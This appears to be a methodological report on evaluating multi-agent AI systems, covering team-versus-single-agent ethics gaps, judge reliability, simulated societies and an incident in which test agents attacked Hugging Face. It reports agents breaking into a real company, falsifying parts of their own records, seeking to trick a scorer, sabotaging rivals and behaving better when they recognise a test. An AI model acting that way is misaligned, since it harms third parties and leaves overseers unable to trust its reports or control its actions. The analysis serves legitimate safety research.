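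Some of the harm may come from mistakes. In one run of the news task, the team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but its program ranked the articles most likely to be false first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. The ranking would make sense as a list for moderators to check, so the agent that wrote it may have misunderstood its part of the job. Readers would see the same false articles whether the agent misunderstood its job or knowingly traded accuracy for views. A clearer specification would fix a misunderstanding but might do nothing about a deliberate trade-off.

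### AI judges as a source of error

Shen and colleagues had seven AI models from different developers score the consulting proposals, then averaged the scores. The models used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Shen and colleagues then paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They told the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording.

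| Average ethics score (0 to 1) | Single agent | Organisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Human raters | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The human ratings support the direction of the result but suggest that the AI judges exaggerate its size somewhat. The rank correlation between human and AI scores for individual proposals was 0.57, so an AI judge's score for any one proposal is only a rough guide. Some of that disagreement may be human error. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed.

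Two AI judges can agree closely and still share a bias. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used two Claude models to score 9,793 consulting runs. Their ethics scores correlated at 0.95, so the scores are repeatable, but the same company made both the judges and the models they were judging. Human ratings are a better test of whether the scores measure ethics.

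Missing scores can distort a comparison as much as wrong ones. Srinivasan and colleagues left out runs that produced no proposal, whereas refusals got top marks in the earlier experiment. This removed the most runs, 124 of 150, for a single Sonnet 4.6 agent with instructions that put business first. If most of those were refusals, the single agent's average leaves out its best behaviour. For Opus 4.7 under the same instructions, 81 of 150 single-agent runs had no score, 66 of them because requests to the judge had failed. The second judge had scored those 66. Using its scores changed the gap between the team and the single agent from 0.81 to 0.74 points for a team without managers and from 0.95 to 1.22 for a team with them, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

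The software tasks need no judge, because a script can count missed patients or false articles. These counts can still mislead. The news program has to recommend 50 articles from a test set with only 45 genuine ones, so it can look safer by returning a shorter list. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore dropped runs with 35 articles or fewer.

### The gap does not shrink steadily with better models

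When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. They found no general gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly whether it worked alone or in an organisation.

The follow-up tested five Claude models. Its standard team had a project manager, who divided the job into eight parts, and eight coders, who worked in a shared folder and could not message one another. The table shows how far the team's safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points:

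| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

The sepsis gap almost vanished with Opus 4.5, but the next models were not consistently safe in teams. The two experiments organised their teams differently, so the model alone may not explain the change. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company cannot test a team on one task and assume it will behave similarly on another.

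The sepsis result also depends on what counts as good conduct. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so if the program treats *n* patients, the average cost is

$$\frac{4000n + 500(100 - n)}{100} = 500 + 35n$$

The client wants to keep the average to $1,000, which pays for 14 treatments and catches at most half the cases. The client also wants to catch at least 95% of cases, but that takes 27 treatments and an average of at least $1,445, so the client can't have both. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard. A hospital regulator would do better to set a minimum share of cases caught, because a single agent can also miss too many.

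### Who checks the finished program

The gap might come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. To test this explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each sepsis run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. They calculated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after allowing for these steps:

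| Allowing for | Single agent's advantage in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model used | 0.241 |
| Testing | 0.184 |
| Testing and seeing harm | 0.168 |
| Testing, seeing harm and trying to fix it | 0.039 |

The three steps together account for 84% of the advantage, or (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241. In the news task they account for only 16%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

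Srinivasan and colleagues say the 84% is not a causal estimate, because they assigned the arrangements at random but not the testing or the fixing. Most of the shrinkage comes from the last step, and a run in which an agent repairs the program will catch more patients, whatever prompted the repair. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final result when it labeled the records, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. A direct test would run the finished program automatically in every arrangement and show all the agents how many patients it missed. If teams still did worse, lack of testing could not be the reason.

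### Testing remedies one at a time

The same researchers then changed the standard team one feature at a time. They added a group chat, ordinary reviews of each coder's work, or safety-focused reviews. They also tried making every coder responsible for safety, making the manager responsible, and putting one coder in charge of safety with permission to change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work.

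Only combining the specification with the safety lead reliably brought the team's sepsis score back to the range of single agents. The lead alone worked well on three of the five models. Neither reviews nor telling every coder to take personal responsibility reliably helped. Some of the single agents used for comparison had two extra sentences about safety in their instructions. Without that control, a remedy might appear to fix a teamwork problem when a safety reminder would have improved any agent.

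Small benefits could have gone unnoticed. With about 30 runs per arrangement and a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs, a comparison on one model has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

$$2.8 \times 0.27 \times \sqrt{2/30} \approx 0.20$$

A review that raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 10 percentage points would often appear to have no benefit. The safety score also leaves out the cost of the remedies, since a program that treats every patient regardless of the budget catches every case.

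The group chat results are the most useful for anyone considering limits on communication between agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught rose 54 percentage points when the agents could chat, nearly closing the gap with the single agent. The coders had already behaved badly without being able to talk to one another, so conversation cannot have caused the original harm. Dividing up the job is the more likely cause. *Delegated Misalignment*, a 2026 preprint, also points to delegation, reporting that safety training fails to carry over when one agent hands subtasks to others. The chat did not help with Opus 4.6, so communication is not a dependable safeguard.

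### Agents with incompatible instructions

The agents in those teams shared a client. In a contest run by Anthropic, three agents each tried to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at most one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified each by how it ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop.

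Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unsettled after four. The truce rate for Mythos 5 was 98% (95% interval roughly 93% to 99%), so chance cannot explain the two oldest models' much lower rates.

However, an episode counts as a truce no matter how much sabotage came before it. A company that depended on the program would also want to know how often any sabotage occurred and how long the program was unavailable. A truce may not serve the agents' users either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own version, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

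The conflict came from the instructions, so the experiment cannot show how often agents with ordinary instructions will fight. It also does not distinguish hostility towards other agents from persistence against any obstacle. A researcher could replace two of the agents with a simple script that keeps undoing the third agent's changes. If the agent used the same tactics against the script, those tactics would not depend on other agents being present. In a separate test, the researcher could tell all three agents at the start that the others have different instructions. The agents in the original experiment quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and this test would show how much of the sabotage came from that mistake.

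### Exhausting something shared

Agents can also do harm without hostility by using up a shared resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company whose agents draw on one daily allowance of credits for online services. Each agent has reason to take what its own task needs, and together they can spend all the credits before the day ends.

A formula from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) makes exhaustion measurable. Agents harvest a forest whose stock is *S* and cannot exceed *k*. If a share *f* of the agents show restraint in a round, the stock left after the harvest is *S*′ = *Sf*/2, which then grows back to

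$$S_{\text{next}} = \min\left(S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{k}\right),\ k\right)$$

If the stock starts at 100 and all the agents show restraint, 50 is left and grows back to 100. If only half do, 25 is left and the stock recovers to 62.5, then to 42 after another such round. If none do, the forest is permanently destroyed. When the stock is low, what remains roughly triples each round, so the forest survives in the long run only if more than a third is left standing, which requires restraint from more than two thirds of the agents. A researcher can therefore record when the stock starts to fall as well as whether it runs out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a similar measure, which combines how far and how long an energy reserve stays below the level at which it refills fastest.

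A single agent that owns the whole forest is a poor comparison because it keeps everything it saves. Researchers should test whether sharing causes the damage by giving each of the same agents a separate plot to manage. If the agents exhaust their own plots just as quickly, poor planning is the cause rather than sharing.

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, one run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. A single run can prove that such a result is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often it happens. Even if this had been the only run, the true rate could be as low as 2.5%. Anthropic describes it as "one run", so there were probably others, and this may have been the most extreme.

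A handful of decisions could have produced all 2.4 million requests, so they should not be counted as separate observations. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and ten such programs would send that many requests in a little over two hours. The acceptance figure is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the queue could have handled. If it could handle only 117, the agents wasted requests but delayed no work overall, whereas if it could handle 1,000, they blocked most of the useful work. Repeated runs with a known capacity would settle this, especially if other runs gave each agent its own small queue or let it book a time.

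### Similar agents and larger groups

Agents can make the same bad choice because they influence one another or because they are copies of one model. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat, they settled on the same strategy and all cheated at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. Copies of one model might have done this without communicating.

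*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared the words agents chose alone with the words they chose in groups, using four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". In each step of the group game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one word from a pair. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game usually continues until the whole group uses one word.

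In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some of the preferences agents had individually, reversed others, and created preferences where agents had none. Copies of Llama 3.1, for example, leaned towards "straight" over "gay" individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi-4 agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although the four models had almost the same preferences individually.

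Group size made a large difference. GPT-4o has no clear preference between "White" and "African" on its own, but its groups increasingly settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a larger one this luck averages out and a slight bias in how agents respond to mixed experience has time to prevail. A company that tested three agents would need about 200 runs to distinguish 60% from an even split. It could easily conclude that the group was neutral and then deploy a thousand agents. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

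Flint and colleagues could simulate such large groups because an agent with two words and five remembered encounters has only 1,365 possible memories. They recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then ran the simulations from those records. For very large groups, an equation replaces the simulation. If *sₘ* is the share of agents with memory *m*, and *T*(*a*, *b* → *m*) is the probability that an agent with memory *a* ends up with memory *m* after meeting one with memory *b*, then

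$$\text{rate of change of } s_m = \sum_{a,\,b} T(a, b \to m)\, s_a\, s_b \; - \; s_m$$

The sum counts the agents that enter memory *m*, and the last term counts the agents that leave it. For most word pairs, all agents eventually use the same word in the solution.

This is strong evidence of an interaction effect, since the isolated agents have no preference that could explain the result, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between individual and collective preferences, which they say does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. The agents were choosing words in a game, which hurts nobody. Their groups also contained copies of only one model, and any agent could meet any other. The method could still test for harm, for instance by having groups of different sizes choose which of two equally qualified people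 to hire.

### Attributing harm to one part of a team

To find out whether interaction causes a harm, and which part of it, a researcher can compare four kinds of arrangement: one agent alone, the team's agents kept apart, the full team, and the full team with one channel or role removed. The new-hire team might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Arrangement | Runs in which the medical detail leaves the company |
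|---|---|
| One agent does the whole job | 7% |
| Three agents work from fixed forms | 9% |
| Full team, with messages, a shared folder and a reviewer | 20% |
| Full team without messages | 19% |
| Full team without the shared folder | 10% |
| Full team without the reviewer | 26% |

The full team leaks 13 points more often than one agent. Dividing the job accounts for 2 of these points and interaction for the other 11:

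$$20 - 7 = (9 - 7) + (20 - 9) = 2 + 11$$

Removing the folder gets rid of nearly all of the interaction effect, but removing the reviewer makes leaks more frequent. A company with these results should restrict access to the folder and keep the reviewer.

Removing parts one at a time can miss their combined effect. If agents can pass on the medical detail by message or through the folder, removing either may change nothing, and only removing both will stop the leaks. Anthropic found that agents that set prices still colluded through public listings after losing their private channel. Researchers should therefore remove suspected substitutes together as well as separately. Removing a role also removes an agent and its share of the computation, so a fairer test keeps the agent and gives it unrelated work. Each arrangement needs its own runs. About 200 are enough to tell a leak rate of 10% from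 one of 20%, so the six arrangements in this table would take about 1,200.

Neither study of AI organisations includes the second arrangement, in which the agents work separately. Both studies can show that a company would see worse behaviour from a particular team than from one agent, but they cannot fully separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the agents interacting.

The goals in a prompt may affect a team differently from a single agent, even when both start with the same text. The lending request stated that the bank's most profitable customers often came from lower-income households and minority communities, and asked for a strategy that the bank could defend against claims of predatory lending. The team and the single agent both received this text, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. But most agents in a team act on a colleague's summary, which may keep the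 profit target and omit the people affected. To check this, a researcher can give a single agent only the instructions that a team member received. If it behaves just as badly, the summary explains the gap. The researcher can also give every team member the full original request and see whether the team behaves better.

Prompts can also create or remove a gap. When Shen and colleagues told agents to ignore ethics, the consulting gap widened, because single agents refused more often and organisations carried on. In the news task, single agents complied too, and the gap largely disappeared. Across 90 consulting organisations of different sizes and structures, ethics scores rose with the share of agents that had no such instruction, and structure made little difference. A test of whether teams behave worse should therefore use several versions of the prompt, including one that mentions no profit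 target.

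## Checking whether a result holds outside the experiment

A laboratory result can be accurate and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. Suppose the new-hire team leaks medical details in 28% of runs with messages and 10% of runs without them. Someone who concludes that agent teams endanger employees' privacy assumes that the test measured a danger to privacy and that other teams would behave like this one. The first assumption concerns construct validity, whether a test measures what the conclusion claims it does. The second concerns external validity, whether a result holds for other models, tasks and settings, especially real deployment.

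The first thing to check is construct validity, which is whether the experiment measured what its conclusion describes. If the agents leaked only because their instructions hinted that they should, it makes no sense to ask whether a bank's agents would leak as often. A reader can start by writing down what the software recorded for each important word in the conclusion ("leak" might mean an outgoing email that names an illness), then consider what else could explain that record.

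### Instructions that suggest the behaviour

Sometimes agents produce a result because the prompt tells them to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of simulated societies made of language models, gives an example from a study of fake news by Liu and colleagues. The prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should too. When the auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

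A result may not hold outside the experiment if the prompt includes a sentence that describes the behaviour under study and that the simulation could run without. Researchers can test this by deleting the sentence. They can also reword the prompt without changing its meaning, because any edit can shift results a little. With reworded prompts, the fake-news gap was still 16 points.

In the new-hire test, the suspect sentence might be "keep your colleagues fully informed about the employee". Agents that cannot send messages cannot act on this sentence, so giving it to both arms doesn't solve the problem. But if the company's real prompts contain it, it belongs in the test, and the conclusion should mention it.

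### Recalling a known experiment

Language models are trained on text that includes published research and test questions, so a model may reproduce a result from its training data. Researchers call this data leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured its effect by adding test items to the training data of models that look for security flaws. Leaking 20% of the test raised scores by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a comparison of teams, leakage can make discussion look harmful, because discussion can't improve a correct answer that an agent has memorized but can lead the agent to change it.

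A search for copied text will miss some leakage. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) points out that paraphrased and translated test items get past the usual filters. Tasks written after the model's training ended are safer, but they don't help if the model has learned the expected result of the whole experiment. A dispute about conventions centres on that possibility.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of one model play an earlier version of the word-matching game described in the previous section. The agents chose from ten letters instead of two words, and the prompt did not mention a group. With each of four models, groups settled on one letter. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had no preference when their memory was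 empty. In a version with two letters, agents that always used the losing letter could switch everyone else to it. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One was that the simulation's code keeps only the matched word after a success, which makes another match on that word more likely. The other was that the models may recognise a coordination game and act out its known outcome. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified the game and said the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many also predicted that everyone would converge.

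In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the code follows the standard design for such games, and that agreement within pairs does not guarantee agreement across a group, because different pairs can settle on different letters. They also asked models whether they were facing one opponent or a whole population, and every response was "one opponent". If agents had rigidly followed the advice to repeat a successful letter, the group might never have agreed. They added that a model following a fixed script would not switch to a committed minority's letter, and that Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned an established letter even without such a minority.

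The reply is convincing against the idea that each agent knows the ending and steers towards it, but less so against a more modest kind of leakage, in which agents have learned only a local rule of repeating their choice after a match and switching after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 agents did almost exactly this in their second encounter, repeating 99.4% of the time after a match and switching 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. In simple mathematical models of the game, with similar rules and no language model, agents also converge and give in to committed minorities, so neither result can settle the dispute.

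The preference for particular letters is better evidence. Nothing in the research literature favours M over Q, but a Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45% of the time. An agent applying only the theory of the game would treat the two cases alike. However, a single agent also shows this preference when given the right history, so the group did not create it from nothing. A tester could find it by giving one agent many invented histories instead of an empty memory.

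How much the dispute matters depends on the claim. If someone claims that language models form conventions as human societies do, recall is a serious rival explanation. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not use the models to represent people. If the claim is only that groups of these models tend to settle on one arbitrary option, recall matters less, because agents used at work were trained on the same text. It would still matter if the models recognise the game but would not recognise the same structure in an office. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with new symbols would work, and would prefer a completely new game. An easier check is to reverse the payoffs so that agents earn points for choosing different letters. If they still converge, they are repeating what they learned in training.

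### Recognising a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it cannot identify the expected result. It might then behave better than usual or play along with a dramatic scenario. The PIMMUR auditors showed six recent models the instructions from hundreds of studies, and the models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. Earlier models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot, and the auditors take this as a sign that the problem grows with capability. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference may be due to which papers were included. A model that can name a study's purpose when asked may also fail to notice it during the study, and many of the agents in the original studies were older models.

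The auditors measured the effect of recognition in one experiment, which tested the theory that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. The share of three-agent groups that ended up in the pattern the theory predicts was 60.7% when the prompt labelled each relationship and 34.4% when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. Making the agents interact barely changed the share on its own, and most of the drop came after the auditors also gave them varied personalities and hid the theory. But hiding the labels also made the task harder, so some agents may have misread who was a friend.

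For the new-hire test, the researcher can show a fresh copy of the model the fictional files along with some real ones, used with consent, and ask whether each looks like part of a test. If the model suspects 90% of the fictional files and 20% of the real ones, it can tell many of them apart. The researcher can then rewrite the fictional files and check whether the leak rate changes. This check is especially important for claims that a team is safe, because a team could pass by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested.

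### How common these faults are

The PIMMUR audit covered 576 studies from 350 papers and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six principles. Only 14 studies met all six. The shares below leave out studies that did not report enough to judge:

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to a summary written by the researcher | 7.4% |
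| Memory | Agents retain what happened earlier | 16.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the result | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot identify the study's purpose | 62.3% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data about people | 63.9% |

The auditors then re-ran five experiments with the faults corrected. Belief in fake news and the friend-and-enemy pattern became less common, as described above. Agents passing a message along a chain distorted it faster when they were no longer told to be as accurate as possible. Agents also followed the majority less when they joined a discussion instead of reading a count of other agents' answers. The only result that held was that a few members of a growing social network collect most of the friends. The auditors chose studies that had broken a principle, so four out of five is not an estimate of how many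 published results would fail.

One weakness of the audit is that language models judged whether instructions were too leading, and they agreed only moderately with human judges (an average kappa of 0.49). The principles are also meant for claims about human society, and the auditors exempt studies of how groups of machines behave, so the 91.1% is not the share of research on agent teams that is wrong. A test of whether payroll agents leak data doesn't need data about human crowds, but leading instructions can still distort the results, as can agents recognizing the experiment.

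### Identical copies and toy environments

Many experiments fill a group with copies of one model. That is appropriate for studying a company whose agents all run on that model, but not a market in which every company chooses its own. Flint and colleagues found that two groups, each made of copies of a different model, can settle on opposite words, so tests on copies cannot predict what a mixed group will do. Predicting that requires tests of mixed groups in several proportions. Giving copies different job titles would satisfy PIMMUR's first principle, but it is not enough.

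A toy environment leaves out things that affect behaviour at work, such as long documents, deadlines, and consequences for mistakes, so it can make harm look more or less common than it is. In a two-page employee file, a medical detail stands out, which may make an agent more likely to notice that it is private, or more likely to pass it on. A researcher can check for such distortions by adding realistic features one at a time and measuring whether the effect of messaging between agents changes. The final test can replay old files in an isolated copy of the company's systems. If the effect disappears when the files reach a realistic length, the original result applies only to short files.

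### A simulation that ended in "societal collapse"

An environment can be elaborate and still be a toy. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe five simulated towns built by their company, Emergence AI. Each had ten agents, more than 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. The agents had over 120 tools, including tools for punching, stealing and arson, and rules that forbade using those three. They had to earn energy to survive. The simulation was to last 15 days, and only the underlying models differed between towns. The crime counts come from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

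| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| All four models mixed | 352 (the paper counts 237) | 3 |

Caveats disappeared as the story spread. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported the crimes and the extinction for *Fortune* without mentioning that each figure came from one selected run. An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), credits Gemini with having "maintained order", despite its 683 crimes. Another entry, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), describes the arson and violence as emergent harmful behaviours. (The monitor warns that its entries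 do not represent the OECD's official views.)

The terms "crime" and "died" sound more dramatic than the events they record. A "crime" was a successful use of the punching, stealing or arson tool, and agents "died" when they ran out of energy or the others voted them out. Grok's agents committed at least 4.6 crimes per agent per day. Gemini's agents committed crimes at about the same rate and all survived, so the crime rate alone cannot explain the collapse. Other measures depend on how long the agents lived. The Claude town had the most confirmed lies about money, with 18 cases of agents begging for credits while hiding what they had, compared with 4 in the Grok town. But Claude's ten agents lived for 15 days, which gave them far more time to lie. The rates were about 0.12 lies per agent per day for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok.

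Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and report one representative run. They say the overall pattern was consistent but don't say how many runs there were. If they ran the Grok town three times and it collapsed every time, the true chance of collapse could still be as low as 29%. Anyone judging a report like this should ask for the results of every run and the rule used to choose the published one.

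The study compared towns running on different models. No agents lived without contact with others, so the study cannot show that interaction caused the crimes. Its closest evidence comes from a town that mixed models, where the company says that Claude agents picked up coercive tactics from their neighbours. That claim is based on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent in one run. In the same town, Grok agents had a violation rate of 0.4%, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with copies of themselves. By the same reasoning, living with other models made Grok much safer. A proper test would put one agent among scripted neighbours, peaceful in some runs and violent in others, and repeat this many times.

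Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Mishra in an interview for the website Verdict that no safeguards inside a model can keep agents predictable. He recommended the "neuroformal" approach his company is developing, which combines language models with mathematical proofs that software obeys its rules. None of the five towns tested this approach, so the study provides no evidence that it works better than alternatives such as removing the arson tool. This does not make the company's logs wrong, and it has released prompts and logs for others to check. Akkil and colleagues say that they chose the models partly for their low cost, and that their observations are illustrations, not causal claims.

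### Why results expire, and when to test again

A test covers particular versions of particular models, which developers soon replace. The Emergence towns used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by September 2026 the PIMMUR auditors were using Sonnet 5. A new generation can reverse a finding, as the truces between Mythos 5 agents showed. Published tests can also enter the training data of later models, which are then more likely to recall them. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly.

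A reasonable rule is that a finding, whether of harm or of safety, covers only the models tested until someone repeats a reduced version of the test on the new generation. A company would do this before switching its team to a new model. For a finding that supports a regulation, the regulator would commission it within a fixed period of the release, perhaps three months. The repeat needs:

1. Both arms of the original comparison, with the same prompts and tools.
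2. Some of the original tasks and some new ones. A model that does much better on the old tasks may be remembering them.
3. The old model on the new tasks, if it is still available. Otherwise a changed result could come from the tasks.
4. The original threshold for an effect that matters.

Suppose the new model leaks in 11% of 200 runs with messages and 8% of 200 without. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from -2.7 to 8.7. This refutes the claim of a 10-point effect for the new model, but the finding for the old model stands. To say that the effect shrank, the researcher has to compare the two differences directly. The difference fell from 18 points in the old model to 3 in the new one, a drop of 15 with an interval from about 6 to 24, so the effect did shrink, though by an uncertain amount.

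### Reporting what a finding covers

A report should put the models, dates and untested cases in the same sentence or paragraph as the result, because readers tend to copy only the headline. For the new-hire team, it could read: "In October 2026, three agents running on [exact model version] leaked medical details in 28% of 200 runs with messages and 10% of 200 without. We used fictional employees and one team design, and did not test other models or mixed teams." The two studies discussed above would need similar wording:

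| Headline | What the study supports |
|---|---|
| AI agents form their own social conventions | In a matching game published in 2024, groups of copies of Llama 2, 3 or 3.1, or of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version), settled on one letter. The researchers did not test mixed groups or practical tasks. |
| Grok causes societal collapse | In one selected run from spring 2026, ten copies of Grok 4.1 Fast died out in about four days in a game where agents had to earn energy. The developer did not publish the number of runs or test agents without contact. |

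## Learning from incidents and deployed systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. No researcher would get permission to run this as an experiment, setting hundreds of agents on a real company to see whether they would break in together. Incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, in real systems and at a scale few experiments reach. They prove that something can happen, but not how often it happens or whether contact between the agents caused it. Researchers can answer both questions with an experiment that has repeated runs and a comparator, though only for the conditions it reproduces.

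### Steps of an investigation

Suppose an email to a laptop supplier includes a medical detail about a new employee, and the company suspects that messages between its AI agents caused the leak.

1. Preserve the logs. The company saves every agent's messages, actions, prompts and model version where the agents cannot change them. It also keeps the logs of runs in which nothing went wrong, because it will need them for comparison.
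2. Rebuild the timeline. If the IT agent emailed the supplier at 10:02 and the human-resources agent's message arrived at 10:05, that message did not cause the leak.
3. Identify who influenced whom. The investigator looks for the place where the IT agent first met the medical detail. It may have opened the employee's file itself.
4. Ask what would have happened without the contact. The IT agent might have leaked the detail anyway, so the investigator restarts the run with and without the message, as in the earlier payroll example, or finds similar past runs in which no message arrived.

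### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a report on the attack on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

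The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before them. To check whether the transcripts were missing any agents, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the senders. They found a likely sender for all but one, and concluded that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 does not quite establish that (the true share could be about 94.5%), but it makes a large group of unseen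 participants very unlikely.

The check was necessary because the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI first supplied, picked by searching for signs of the break-in, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Only the larger set, picked by whether an agent had used the board, showed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found this in about 7% of transcripts. Every case they found was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler tampering.

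The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the time. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the times on either side. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. The test also over-represents stretches in which agents checked the time often. The estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack that spread over hours, but they may not show which of two agents acted first.

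### How the attack spread

One agent asked on the board for help accessing a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. A second agent took up the request and eventually found a way to read private data, and a third repeated the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Without the board, so many agents probably could not have joined so quickly.

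Wijk and colleagues also describe how some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to collect information. The information would arrive only after their runs had ended, so only other agents could use it.

It is less clear how the influence worked. Agents may have followed orders, copied the majority or responded to useful news. One coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from 15% to 49%. Another agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

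An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Interest in how the test was scored appeared in the reasoning of 97 agents, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. This is more consistent with agents joining because they received useful news than because of orders or loyalty. If so, preventing agents from giving one another orders would not have stopped the attack, because the news would still have spread.

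Contact between agents also prevented some harm. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

### Two accounts of the motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, however, conclude that most agents were mainly looking for details of the automated scorer so that they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

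The accounts overlap more than they seem to. Of the same 100 agents, 89 were classified as having an interest in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was classified as the scorer for about 60% and as solutions or records for about 30%, but Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

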